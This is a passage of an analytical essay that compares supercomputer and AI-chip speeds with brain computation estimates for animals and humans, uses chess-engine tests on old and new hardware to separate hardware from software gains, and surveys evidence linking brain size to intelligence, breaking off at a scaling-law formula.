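Synapse counts would fit Carlsmith's estimate best, since it is based on the signals that arrive at synapses, but few species have reliable ones. One common type of neuron in the mouse cortex has about 8,000 synapses, and its human counterpart has three to four times as many, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*. If every neuron in the human cortex had as many as this type, the cortex would have 4 to 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which fits the usual range for the whole brain. That is 2,000 to 6,000 times as many as a mouse's cortex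 has, whereas the human brain has about 1,100 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

Comparing brains by energy use gives yet another ratio. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* reports that a synapse in a large primate brain may use only a fifth or a sixth as much glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain, as one in a rodent's or a cat's. Humans and rodents would therefore be five or six times closer together on a scale based on energy than on one based on synapses.

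### Five brains compared

The last column of the table converts an adult human figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the total number of neurons.

| Brain | Weight | Neurons | Neurons in the cortex | Brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | About 1 milligram | About 1 million | No cortex | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Mouse | 0.6 g | About 77 million | 10 to 22 million | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| Chimpanzee | 384 g | 28 billion | About 7.4 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
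| Child of five | 1,250 to 1,500 g | About 86 billion | About 16 billion | 10¹⁵ |
| Adult human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 10¹⁵ |

The human figures are the most reliable. Those for the honeybee are round numbers in general use. The mouse's weight comes from *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*. For that weight, Herculano-Houzel's rule for rodents gives 77 million neurons, within the usual estimate of 70 to 100 million. The range for the mouse's cortex assumes that it holds 13% to 28% of all neurons, the share she found in most species.

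The chimpanzee figures are less reliable than they look. The total of 28 billion neurons is an estimate reported in *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* reports 3.7 billion neurons in one half of a single chimpanzee's cortex, based on counts at 742 places, and the table doubles that number to get the cortical figure. The weight comes from a popular magazine article, *How do human and chimpanzee brains differ?*, in How It Works.

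That article also gives a figure of about 49 billion brain cells for chimpanzees, which seems to contradict the 28 billion. The larger figure probably includes glia as well as neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells, and dividing the total by the article's ratio of three and a half gives 49 billion. Comparing 49 billion chimpanzee cells with 86 billion human neurons would wrongly suggest that humans have less than twice as many neurons as chimpanzees.

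A human brain weighs 3.9 times as much as a chimpanzee's and has 3.1 times as many neurons and 2.2 times as many cortical neurons. The last ratio agrees with *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, which gives humans roughly twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes. But it is the least certain of the three, because counts of human cortical neurons vary so much. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, which would put the ratio anywhere between 1.4 and 2.8. The lowest count for any person in those studies was 7.2 billion, slightly below the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion. We can't infer that person's intelligence from the count because, as Herculano-Houzel warns, a rule that holds between species need not hold within one.

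She also doubts that three times the neurons means three times the ability. Because neurons work in combination, she suggests that ability may rise much faster than their number, and perhaps jump at certain thresholds. The ratios here therefore compare only hardware.

### The hardware of a child

Most of the growth in the brain's hardware is over within a few years of birth, even though "child" sounds like a stage on the way to "adult", as "chimpanzee" sounds like a stage on the way to "human".

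A two-week-old's brain has 36% of the adult volume, rising to 72% at one year and 83% at two, according to *Insights into the Brain*. Even the two-week-old's brain is larger than an adult chimpanzee's, which weighs about a quarter as much as an adult human's. Other scans suggest faster early growth, and *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan* gives about 64% within the first three months. By around age six the brain is as large as an adult's, according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018). The number of neurons settles even earlier, because the cortex produces its neurons before birth, in only about 112 days.

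Children also have more synapses per unit of tissue than adults. The standard evidence, described in *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases*, comes from 21 brains examined after death, aged from newborn to 90. In one layer of one frontal region, synapse density peaked at one to two years of age, at about 50% above the adult average, and fell between two and sixteen. If the whole brain followed this pattern, a two-year-old would have 0.83 × 1.5 = 1.25 times as many synapses as an adult.

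Researchers disagree about when the peak comes. Benveniste and colleagues put it at two to three years. *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells* cites a study of the tiny bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit, which found a peak at age three and a surplus that disappeared only in the third decade of life. The size of the peak is also uncertain. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* points out that many of the brains used in the early studies may have come from people between 60 and 80, which could have affected the results.

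A child's extra synapses may not justify a higher rating. A sixteen-year-old has fewer synapses than a two-year-old and can do far more, so the surplus may be raw material for learning rather than additional computing power.

The brain's energy use peaks later, at about five. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined earlier brain scans to work out how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak, the brain uses the equivalent of about 66% of the whole body's resting energy use. Northwestern University's summary of the study, *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), says a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's. Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, instead measured blood flow to the brain in 82 people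 aged up to 60 and found a peak at 5.6 years.

The factor of two may be too high. The brain burns glucose with oxygen, and *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that a six-year-old's brain uses oxygen at a rate only 25% above a young adult's. Benveniste and colleagues calculate that if children's brains turned the unburnt glucose into new tissue, they would double in size within a month. If they turned it into lactate, scans should show more lactate than the team found. The team suspects that the constant researchers used to convert the older scans into glucose use was wrong. With an updated value, the mismatch between glucose and oxygen shrinks or disappears.

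A five-year-old's brain is thus roughly equal to an adult's in size and number of neurons, has somewhat more synapses, and uses between 1.25 and 2 times as much energy. None of these measures puts the child halfway between a chimpanzee and an adult. Measured by energy use, a steadily improving computer would reach the adult's level before the child's.

### Testing the claim with one brain estimate

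The fastest supercomputer of June 1997, ASCI Red, ran at 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the fastest of 2026, LineShine, runs at 2.198 × 10¹⁸. If a human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ASCI Red was equivalent to about 0.001 human brains, or about 92 million neurons, slightly more than a mouse has. LineShine is equivalent to about 2,200 adult human brains.

Other ways of converting change the result for the 1997 machine only slightly. It equals 2.7 mice by brain weight and between two and seven by synapses. The estimate for the human brain affects the results much more, as the next table shows for four values from Carlsmith's range. Herculano-Houzel counted 857 million neurons in the agouti, a large South American rodent. The baboon's count is a rough estimate from her remark that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons.

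| Estimate for a human brain (FLOP/s) | ASCI Red in 1997, as a number of neurons | Nearest animal | LineShine in 2026, in adult human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 9.2 billion | Baboon (about 11 billion) | 220,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 920 million | Agouti (857 million) | 22,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 92 million | Mouse (77 million) | 2,200 |
| 10¹⁷ | 920,000 | Honeybee (1 million) | 22 |

The 1997 machine falls short of a chimpanzee in every row, though it reaches a third of the chimpanzee's level in the 10¹³ row. The claim therefore overstates that machine's computing power. It understates today's by much more, since the 2026 machine is far beyond a child in every row.

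### Why a different estimate can't rescue it

Changing the estimate of the human brain's computing power moves both machines on the scale by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose a human brain needs *E* FLOP/s and a chimpanzee brain needs a fraction *c* of that. For the claim to hold for an adult-sized brain, the 1997 machine has to run at *c* × *E* and today's at *E*. Today's machine therefore has to be 1/*c* times as fast as the 1997 one, whatever the value of *E*.

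In the table of five brains, 1/*c* ranges from 2.2 to 3.9. The largest value rises to about 8 if the glucose figures are taken to mean that the child has twice an adult's hardware. The speed of the fastest supercomputer has grown 2.06 million-fold.

If either end of the claim is right, the other is far off. If ASCI Red matched a chimpanzee, matching a human brain takes 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and LineShine matches 670,000 people. With the top speed doubling every 17 months, computers would have reached the human level 27 months after ASCI Red, by the autumn of 1999. If LineShine matches a child today, ASCI Red matched 42,000 neurons in 1997, about 4% as many as a honeybee has.

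The computing needed to match a brain may grow faster than its number of neurons, perhaps because each additional neuron makes the others harder to replace. If it grew with the square of the number of neurons, matching a human brain would take about nine times as much computing as matching a chimpanzee's, which would still leave a gap of more than 200,000-fold. Closing the gap completely would require the thirteenth power. Under that rule, if LineShine matches one human, a computer could match a mouse by doing one operation every few tens of trillions of years.

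Even price-performance, which had the smallest long-run increase in the earlier comparison of machines, has probably grown about 100,000-fold since 1997, far more than eightfold.

### How 1997 could come out as a chimpanzee

The chimpanzee-to-child claim comes without a calculation, so the two that follow are reconstructions of how someone could have reached it.

For 1997, the closest match uses Deep Blue's chess chips. Moravec rated them at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, which is 30% of his earlier estimate of 10¹³ for the human brain. A chimpanzee has 33% as many neurons as a human. This is a plausible origin for the comparison, because Moravec published both of his figures and Deep Blue's chess match took place in 1997.

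But the result depends on both numbers. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, and he never said that Deep Blue had 30% of a brain's power. The next table shows how many neurons the 1997 result would be with other choices of the two numbers.

| Machine in 1997 | Human brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | At 10¹⁴ | At 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess chips (3 × 10¹²) | 26 billion: a chimpanzee | 2.6 billion: a small monkey | 260 million: three mice |
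| Deep Blue, ordinary processors (1.1 × 10¹⁰) | 98 million: a mouse | 10 million: an eighth of a mouse | 1 million: a honeybee |
| Personal computer (10⁸) | 860,000: a honeybee | 86,000: less than a tenth of a honeybee | 8,600: less than a hundredth of a honeybee |

Only one of the nine results is a chimpanzee, and it is for chips that could only play chess. The "small monkey" falls between the owl monkey, with 1.5 billion neurons, and the capuchin, with 3.7 billion.

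Moravec took the match as support for 10¹⁴. On that estimate, Deep Blue had one thirtieth of the brain's computing power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. On the earlier estimate of 10¹³, Kasparov would have needed an efficiency of about 30%, which is harder to believe because the brain did not evolve to play chess. The argument is weak support for either number because it assumes that Deep Blue's program used its hardware well.

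A general-purpose computer can also be compared to a chimpanzee. Scaling Moravec's retina figure by energy use gives 4 × 10¹² operations per second for the human brain. ASCI Red had 27% of that, or about four-fifths of a chimpanzee's computing power. Anyone who accepts this estimate must also accept that LineShine has the computing power of 550,000 human brains.

### How today could come out as a child

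The match for a child is a single AI chip rather than a supercomputer. Nvidia's H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which equals Carlsmith's central figure for one human brain. Since a five-year-old's brain has about the same hardware as an adult's, the chip matches a child and an adult equally well.

The AI chips in the American supercomputer Lux each reach nearly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which equals about one human brain by Sharma's central estimate of 10¹⁶ and almost ten by Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. In 64-bit arithmetic, the precision used for ASCI Red, each chip equals only about a quarter of a chimpanzee brain.

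In the two reconstructions, the H100 is about 330 times as fast as Deep Blue's chess chips, but the brain estimate also rises by a factor of 100, from 10¹³ for 1997 to 10¹⁵ for today. The threefold rise is the ratio of these two increases, about 3.3, which is close to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Computers would have gone from one chimpanzee to a hundred humans if the brain estimate were 10¹³ at both dates, and from three mice to one human if it were 10¹⁵.

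A 1997 personal computer would be a more natural comparison for a single H100 chip than Deep Blue is, and the H100 is ten million times as fast as a PC from that year.

### Repeating the check with other figures

Anyone can repeat this test in a few minutes with different machines or a different brain estimate. Suppose someone claims that computers went from matching a chimpanzee's brain with ASCI Red to matching a human's with Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer, and prefers to use Sharma's brain estimate and count cortical neurons.

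1. Write down the speed of both machines, using the same kind of machine, the same test and the same precision. ASCI Red ran at 1.068 × 10¹² FLOP/s and Fugaku runs at about 4 × 10¹⁷.
2. Choose one estimate for the human brain and keep it for both dates. Here it is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
3. Multiply it by the animal's share of whatever quantity you are converting by. A chimpanzee has 7.4 billion of a human's 16 billion cortical neurons, or 46%, so its brain needs 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
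4. Divide each machine's speed by the figure for the brain it is supposed to match. ASCI Red comes to 1/4,300 of a chimpanzee and Fugaku to 40 humans.
5. Divide the later speed by the earlier one and compare the result with the ratio between the two brains. Fugaku is about 370,000 times as fast as ASCI Red, but a human has only 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. With a mismatch this large, no brain estimate can make both halves of the claim true.
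6. If the two ratios do roughly agree, repeat step 4 with a brain estimate a hundred times lower and one a hundred times higher. The animals will change, and the range of results is a fairer answer than any one of them.

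## Separating faster hardware from better software, with chess as the test

In *ROBOT* (1998), Moravec put Deep Blue at about 3% of a brain's computing power. He supported his estimate of the brain's power by arguing that Kasparov might plausibly use his brain for chess at about that efficiency. But that share depends on Deep Blue's program, because a better program would have reached the same level on a slower machine. In 1997 nobody could measure how much slower, because the better programs didn't exist yet. Several people have since tested how well newer programs would play on computers from the 1990s.

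Chess players and programs are rated on the Elo scale, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A player who leads by *d* points can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, which is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400. Kasparov's rating at the time of the match was about 2,850. By Moravec's account, the best programs rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore for this rise.

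### A modern program at 1990s speeds

*Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from 2020, tested how well Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, plays with little computing time. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs for it are still poor. The post ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and older programs, and used old benchmarks to convert the slowed-down speeds to MIPS.

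At the speed of a good 1997 desktop computer, Stockfish 8 still rated about 3,000. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Moravec rated Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, or 44,000 times as much.

A follow-up by the same author, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced the MIPS conversion with measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on old processors. This moved the date at which a desktop computer running a 2016 program could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Desktop computers running the programs of their own time reached that level only in about 2006, so the newer program could have brought the date forward by about ten years.

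The follow-up's figures suggest that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a PC from even before 1997. It rated 2,802 with 68,300 positions per move and 2,977 with 136,500, so reaching Kasparov's level takes roughly 85,000 per move. The ratings assume 22.5 seconds per move, and in that time a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, at 6,200 positions a second, would examine 140,000. At the three minutes per move of the 1997 match, 470 positions a second would be enough, and a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 examines about 1,000. According to the follow-up, matching speeds to years this far back could be wrong by a factor of a few.

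Counting positions also avoids having to convert Deep Blue's speed into instructions. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions per move, over 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs to play at Kasparov's level. Programs differ in how they count positions, but not by nearly enough to explain a gap this large. Modern programs are much better at identifying early which continuations they can ignore.

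One weakness of these tests is that they ran on modern computers. In a comment under *Measuring hardware overhang*, the author says Stockfish had 1 gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

### Carlini's tests on a Pentium Pro

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem in 2026 by using a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor from 1995, with 64 megabytes of memory. He tested two programs. Crafty dates from 1996, so it shows what a desktop computer could do at the time of the match. Stockfish is a modern program, and he had to convert it from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic and shrink its working memory before it would run. He then improved both with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* reports the ratings:

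| Program | Time per move | Rating before improvements | Rating after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 1 second | 2,000 | Not reported |
| Crafty | 10 seconds | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Stockfish | 1 second | 2,500 | 2,850 |
| Stockfish | 10 seconds | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Stockfish | 30 seconds | Not reported | Almost 3,200 |

The computer played far below Kasparov's level with software from its own time, but with better software it matched him using one second per move and was well ahead using ten. The improved Crafty gained 600 points on the same processor.

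The results roughly agree with the earlier tests. If the Pentium Pro is faster than the 75 MHz Pentium only in proportion to its clock speed, it examines about 165,000 positions in ten seconds. The 2021 figures give a rating of about 2,990 for that many positions, and Carlini got 3,000 before his improvements. The agreement may be partly luck, since different versions of Stockfish play at different strengths when they examine the same number of positions.

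### What the tests do to Moravec's check

A 200 MHz Pentium Pro runs at 200 MIPS if it completes one instruction per clock tick, or 400 MIPS if it completes two. Moravec's figure for the human brain is 100 million MIPS, so the Pentium Pro that matched Kasparov's rating had two to four millionths of a brain's computing power, compared with 3% for Deep Blue.

If Moravec's brain estimate is right, the same reasoning now implies that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of a few millionths. If his efficiency was instead 3%, matching a brain would take only about 7,000 to 13,000 MIPS, roughly ten times what Moravec calculated for a single retina. The match can't settle which is right, because it provides only the machine's speed, not the brain's speed or its efficiency at chess.

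A few millionths is still too high for a fair comparison, because Stockfish reached a rating of 2,850 with one second per move, while Deep Blue had an average of three minutes. A machine 180 times slower could do the same work in three minutes. It would need only 1 or 2 MIPS, about Moravec's estimate for an insect, though no computer that slow had 64 megabytes of memory.

A good program can play chess or do arithmetic with very little computation, so neither task can confirm the 10¹⁴ figure, though none of this shows that the figure is wrong.

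### Old programs on new computers

Running an old program on a new computer measures the contribution of hardware directly. Paul Christiano, who commented on the brain estimates discussed earlier, asked for such a test, and *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes an attempt. The first choice was Fritz, a leading program in 1997, but versions from before 2001 can't communicate with modern testing software. The test instead used Rebel 6, another strong program of the period, which lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. Losing every game shows that Rebel is weaker but not by how much. Published ratings put Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium 1,129 points behind Stockfish, and with that gap the expected result is one draw in about 2,200 games.

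A second test compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one. Better software was therefore worth five doublings of speed, compared with about three from better hardware.

The post also divides the gain in rating between hardware and software. Running Stockfish 3 on a computer eight times as fast raised its rating by 189 points. The total gap between the two versions is 379 points on a list that compares many programs, but 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, in which versions of Stockfish play each other. Hardware therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the progress and software for the rest. The author had time only for fast games, with 30 seconds or less each, and assumed that slower games would give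 similar results.

Carlini's tests of Crafty support the same conclusion. On a modern AMD Ryzen 7 processor, the original 1996 program rated 2,600, still below Kasparov's level and 400 points below the improved version on the Pentium Pro. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the time per move on the Ryzen, so the exact gain from the faster processor is unclear.

### How much a faster computer is worth

Doubling a computer's speed has the same effect as doubling its time per move, so both kinds of test show how playing strength rises with computation. The 2021 follow-up started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move and halved the number twelve times. The first halving lowered its rating by only 14 points, and the last lowered it by 335.

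The 14-point figure is not reliable. It corresponds to a score of 52% over 100 games, which could easily happen by chance between two equal programs. The overall pattern is much clearer, because the first six halvings together lowered the rating by 272 points and the last six lowered it by 1,127.

Other estimates fall in between. In a text on parallel computing, Robinson (1995) extrapolated from earlier experiments by Ken Thompson and expected each doubling to add about 40 points for ratings above 2,500, though he called the extrapolation naive. Moravec's history gives an average of 82 points per doubling, if the ten-millionfold increase in move sequences counts as 23 doublings. That average includes gains that came from better ideas rather than faster hardware.

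| Evidence | Range of ratings | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, slowest six steps | 1,903 to 3,030 | 188 |
| Moravec's history, 1956 to 1997 | 800 to 2,700 | 82 (includes better software) |
| Carlini's improved Stockfish, 1 to 10 seconds | 2,850 to 3,100 | 75 |
| Stockfish 8, fastest six steps | 3,030 to 3,302 | 45 |
| Robinson's extrapolation | Above 2,500 | 40 |

More computation always helped in these tests, but each doubling helped less at the highest levels. How soon the gains shrank depended on the program. For Houdini 3, a program from 2013, a doubling still added 70 points at up to 4 million positions per move, while for Stockfish 8 the gain fell below 70 points at about 1 million. This may be because the developers tuned the two programs for different speeds.

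A machine's brain-equivalent is therefore a poor guide to its playing strength. Doubling the brain-equivalent could add 40 rating points or 300, depending on the program and on how fast the machine already was.

Chess programmers disagree about how much better software can improve play on slow hardware. One contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* estimates that Stockfish 17.1 would examine only 350 positions a second on a 386 and still play at a rating above 3,000. Others there mention an estimate that modern techniques would add only 200 points on the 6502, an 8-bit chip used in early home computers. The best program on the Swedish rating list of 1984 ran on that chip and was rated 1,631, so a 200-point gain would bring it to 1,831, still the level of an ordinary club player.

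A contributor to *Best search algorithms for ancient hardware* thinks that modern programs would lose to old ones on old hardware. Some modern programs look up the value of the pieces in a one-megabyte table, which is larger than the memory of an early home computer. They also save time by skipping continuations that look safe, which works only if they search deeply enough to notice their mistakes. These are guesses based on experience, and nobody in the threads reports a match that tests them. The guesses fit the steep losses at the bottom of the Stockfish 8 tests, where better software could not make up for having almost no time to search.

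### From program ratings to human opponents

The claim that a Pentium Pro could have beaten Kasparov relies on ratings that programs get mostly by playing other programs, and those ratings are only loosely tied to human ones. Tom's Hardware gives modern Stockfish 3,300 points, Hackaday's *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC* (2026) about 3,700, and Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, 3,653. The differences come partly from hardware, time limits and the choice of opponents.

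Tom's Hardware and Hackaday draw different conclusions from Carlini's work. According to the Tom's Hardware headline, the Pentium Pro would crush Kasparov nine times out of ten, which is the expected score for a rating lead of 400 points. Hackaday concludes only that it could probably have beaten him in at least a few games, and that nobody will ever know for certain. Hackaday's conclusion is safer, but even if the machine's rating of almost 3,200 were 200 points too high, its expected score against a player rated 2,800 would still be about three-quarters of the points.

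People can also do better or worse against a computer than their ratings predict. In 1984 the chess master David Levy played Cray Blitz, a program of about his own strength that ran on a supercomputer, and won 4–0 by exploiting the typical weaknesses of computers. Hsu cites this match as an example of what a computer faces against a well-prepared opponent. He also describes how Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 4.5–1.5 to a PC program in fast games, where even the best players make simple mistakes, and then beat the same program 1.5–0.5 in slower ones.

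Kasparov lost to a desktop computer in 1994, three years before the Deep Blue rematch. According to a contributor to *Chess Genius 3 Beat Kasparov on a Pentium 90?*, the program Chess Genius 3 beat him at the Intel Grand Prix on a 90 MHz Pentium. The games were fast, so the result is weak evidence of how a match at three minutes per move would have gone.

### Running a program and finding one

The Pentium Pro had enough computing power to run a champion-level program in 1995, but nobody had such a program. Finding one took another two decades and far more computation than running it requires.

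Developers improve Stockfish by making a small change and playing thousands of fast games to see whether it helps. Suppose testing one change takes 1,000 one-minute games on a computer that examines 7.8 million positions a second, the speed the 2021 follow-up uses as an example. The computer would examine 4.7 × 10¹¹ positions during the test. A 75 MHz Pentium would need almost two and a half years to examine that many.

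The gap is wider for programs that learn. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, rates about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reaches that level with about half the computation. A Pentium could therefore run Leela's finished network, if it fits in memory, but could not have trained it in any reasonable time.

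Carlini's improvements also depended on modern computing, since Claude was trained at large scale. Human programmers could have made the same changes to Crafty in 1996 if they had known which ones to make, but much of that knowledge came from years of testing on faster machines.

IBM couldn't wait for better software, so it gave Deep Blue 480 chips to make up for a search that was wasteful by later standards. For a builder in 1997, 3 million MIPS is a better estimate than 200 MIPS of the computing needed to beat the champion, because only Deep Blue's method was available.

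Brain estimates such as Carlsmith's likewise cover only running a finished program, not finding one. A computer can have a brain-equivalent well above 1 and still be useless without a good program, as a Pentium Pro was against Kasparov in 1995. A much slower computer might also be enough once someone finds a good program.

We can't tell from chess how much slower. The game has fixed rules, a small board and a clear result, which makes programs easy to test and improve. The 2020 post predicts that better software will bring similar diminishing returns on many other problems, or reach a limit, because old machines have too little memory and respond too slowly. For example, no algorithm could make an Atari drive a car. IEEE Spectrum's *How computer chess changed programming*, an interview with Hsu and the computer-chess historian Monty Newborn, describes Deep Blue as a machine that knew just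 one thing and did it really well. Stockfish needs far less hardware, but it too can only play chess.

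## Checking whether more computation goes with more intelligence

Calling a computer "a child" suggests that it can do many different things, whereas a chess program has only one skill. To conclude that a computer with as much computation as a child is also as intelligent as a child, we need evidence that brains and machines with more computing power are more capable in general. Biologists have looked for such a link in animals and people, and AI developers have measured one in their models.

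### Brain size and problem-solving in animals

MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self control*, gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. Beran (2015) describes both tasks in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In one, an animal finds food in the same place several times, then watches someone move it. The animal fails if it keeps searching the old place. In the other, it learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

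A species' brain volume predicted its score better than anything else the team tried, including brain size relative to body size. Great apes scored highest. But the 36 species included only seven bird species, and none was a crow or raven.

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table compares their results with some earlier ones.

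| Species | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Correct first reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80.0% |
| Capuchin monkey | 66.6 | 95.9% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92.0% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |

A wolf's brain is 24 times as large as a jackdaw's, but the wolves failed almost eight times as often. Among the ten bird species with results, however, larger brains went with better scores.

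The cylinder task is too easy to rank the best species. Chimpanzees and ravens both got every trial right, so it can't show which is more capable, or how far either is from a human. Kabadayi and colleagues also agree with Beran that it tests whether an animal can hold back a movement, which is less than most people mean by self-control. Experience also affects the scores. Four of the bird species in the original study improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were still learning what a transparent surface is, while the ravens, crows and jackdaws had known such surfaces since they were young.

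A later analysis of the same data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that the link with brain size was significant only in monkeys and apes. For the other mammals the p-value was 0.71, so a correlation at least as strong would appear 71% of the time even if there were no real link. MacLean's result may therefore be specific to monkeys and apes rather than a general law.

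Other tasks give the idea more support. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review, reports that among 39 species of carnivore, those with larger brains for their bodies were better at solving a problem, though it calls the whole hypothesis "highly controversial". The problem was opening a puzzle box, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* adds that species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. In songbirds, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that success rose with both absolute and relative brain size.

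Crows are less of a puzzle if the number of neurons matters more than brain volume. Birds pack their neurons tightly, and a crow has about as many in its pallium, the counterpart of the cortex, as some monkeys with much larger brains. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tested this idea by surveying 83 people. They read descriptions, which didn't name the animals, of how four species behave in the wild: a bird and a primate with similar numbers of neurons, and another bird and primate with twice as many. On the whole, people judged the two with more neurons to be more intelligent, largely because those two used tools a lot. The result therefore depends on one kind of behaviour in four species.

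Elephants have more neurons than people in total but fewer in the cortex, so *Neurons And Intelligence* counts only cortical neurons. This is less convincing because it doesn't work for every species. By one estimate, the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human number. Perhaps whales are more intelligent than anyone has been able to test, or perhaps life in the open ocean gives them little to learn from and nothing to make tools with. But changing which neurons to count until humans rank first doesn't test whether more computation goes with more intelligence.

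### Brain volume and test scores among people

Within one species, brain size predicts very little about ability. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nave and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem of combining many small studies by using brain scans of 13,608 people in Britain, and found a correlation of 0.19.

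A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. IQ tests have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score only 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points above average. Brain volume itself varies quite a lot between people. In one sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres.

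Even with a link this weak among people, the link between species could still be strong, because people differ in many ways besides size, such as education and health. But the weak link makes a threefold difference in hardware a poor basis for predicting how much ability will differ.

### Chimpanzees, orangutans and toddlers on the same tests

The most direct evidence on chimpanzees and children comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young for school or reading to have helped. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on every test. The team's rival hypothesis was that humans have special skills for learning from other people.

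Some of the tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, telling which of two quantities is larger, or choosing a tool. The children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% on these, and the orangutans averaged 59%. The children scored 74% on the other tests, which were social, and the apes scored about half that. The children were better at understanding gestures, copying someone's solution to a problem and reading people's intentions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

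A two-year-old's brain is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but toddlers and chimpanzees had the same average score on the physical tasks. A machine that matched the chimpanzees' average on these tasks would therefore match the toddlers' average too.

The social results may overstate the children's lead, because humans gave the tests and an ape might follow another ape's cues more readily. The equal scores on physical tasks don't last, and children go on to do far more than chimpanzees. Herrmann thinks their social skills let them learn language and mathematics. If she is right, a modest early advantage in learning from others grows into a very large one, and we couldn't tell how large from the ratio of brain sizes.

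### How performance rises with training compute

For AI models the relation between computation and performance is much better established, because developers can train the same kind of model at many sizes. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

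loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

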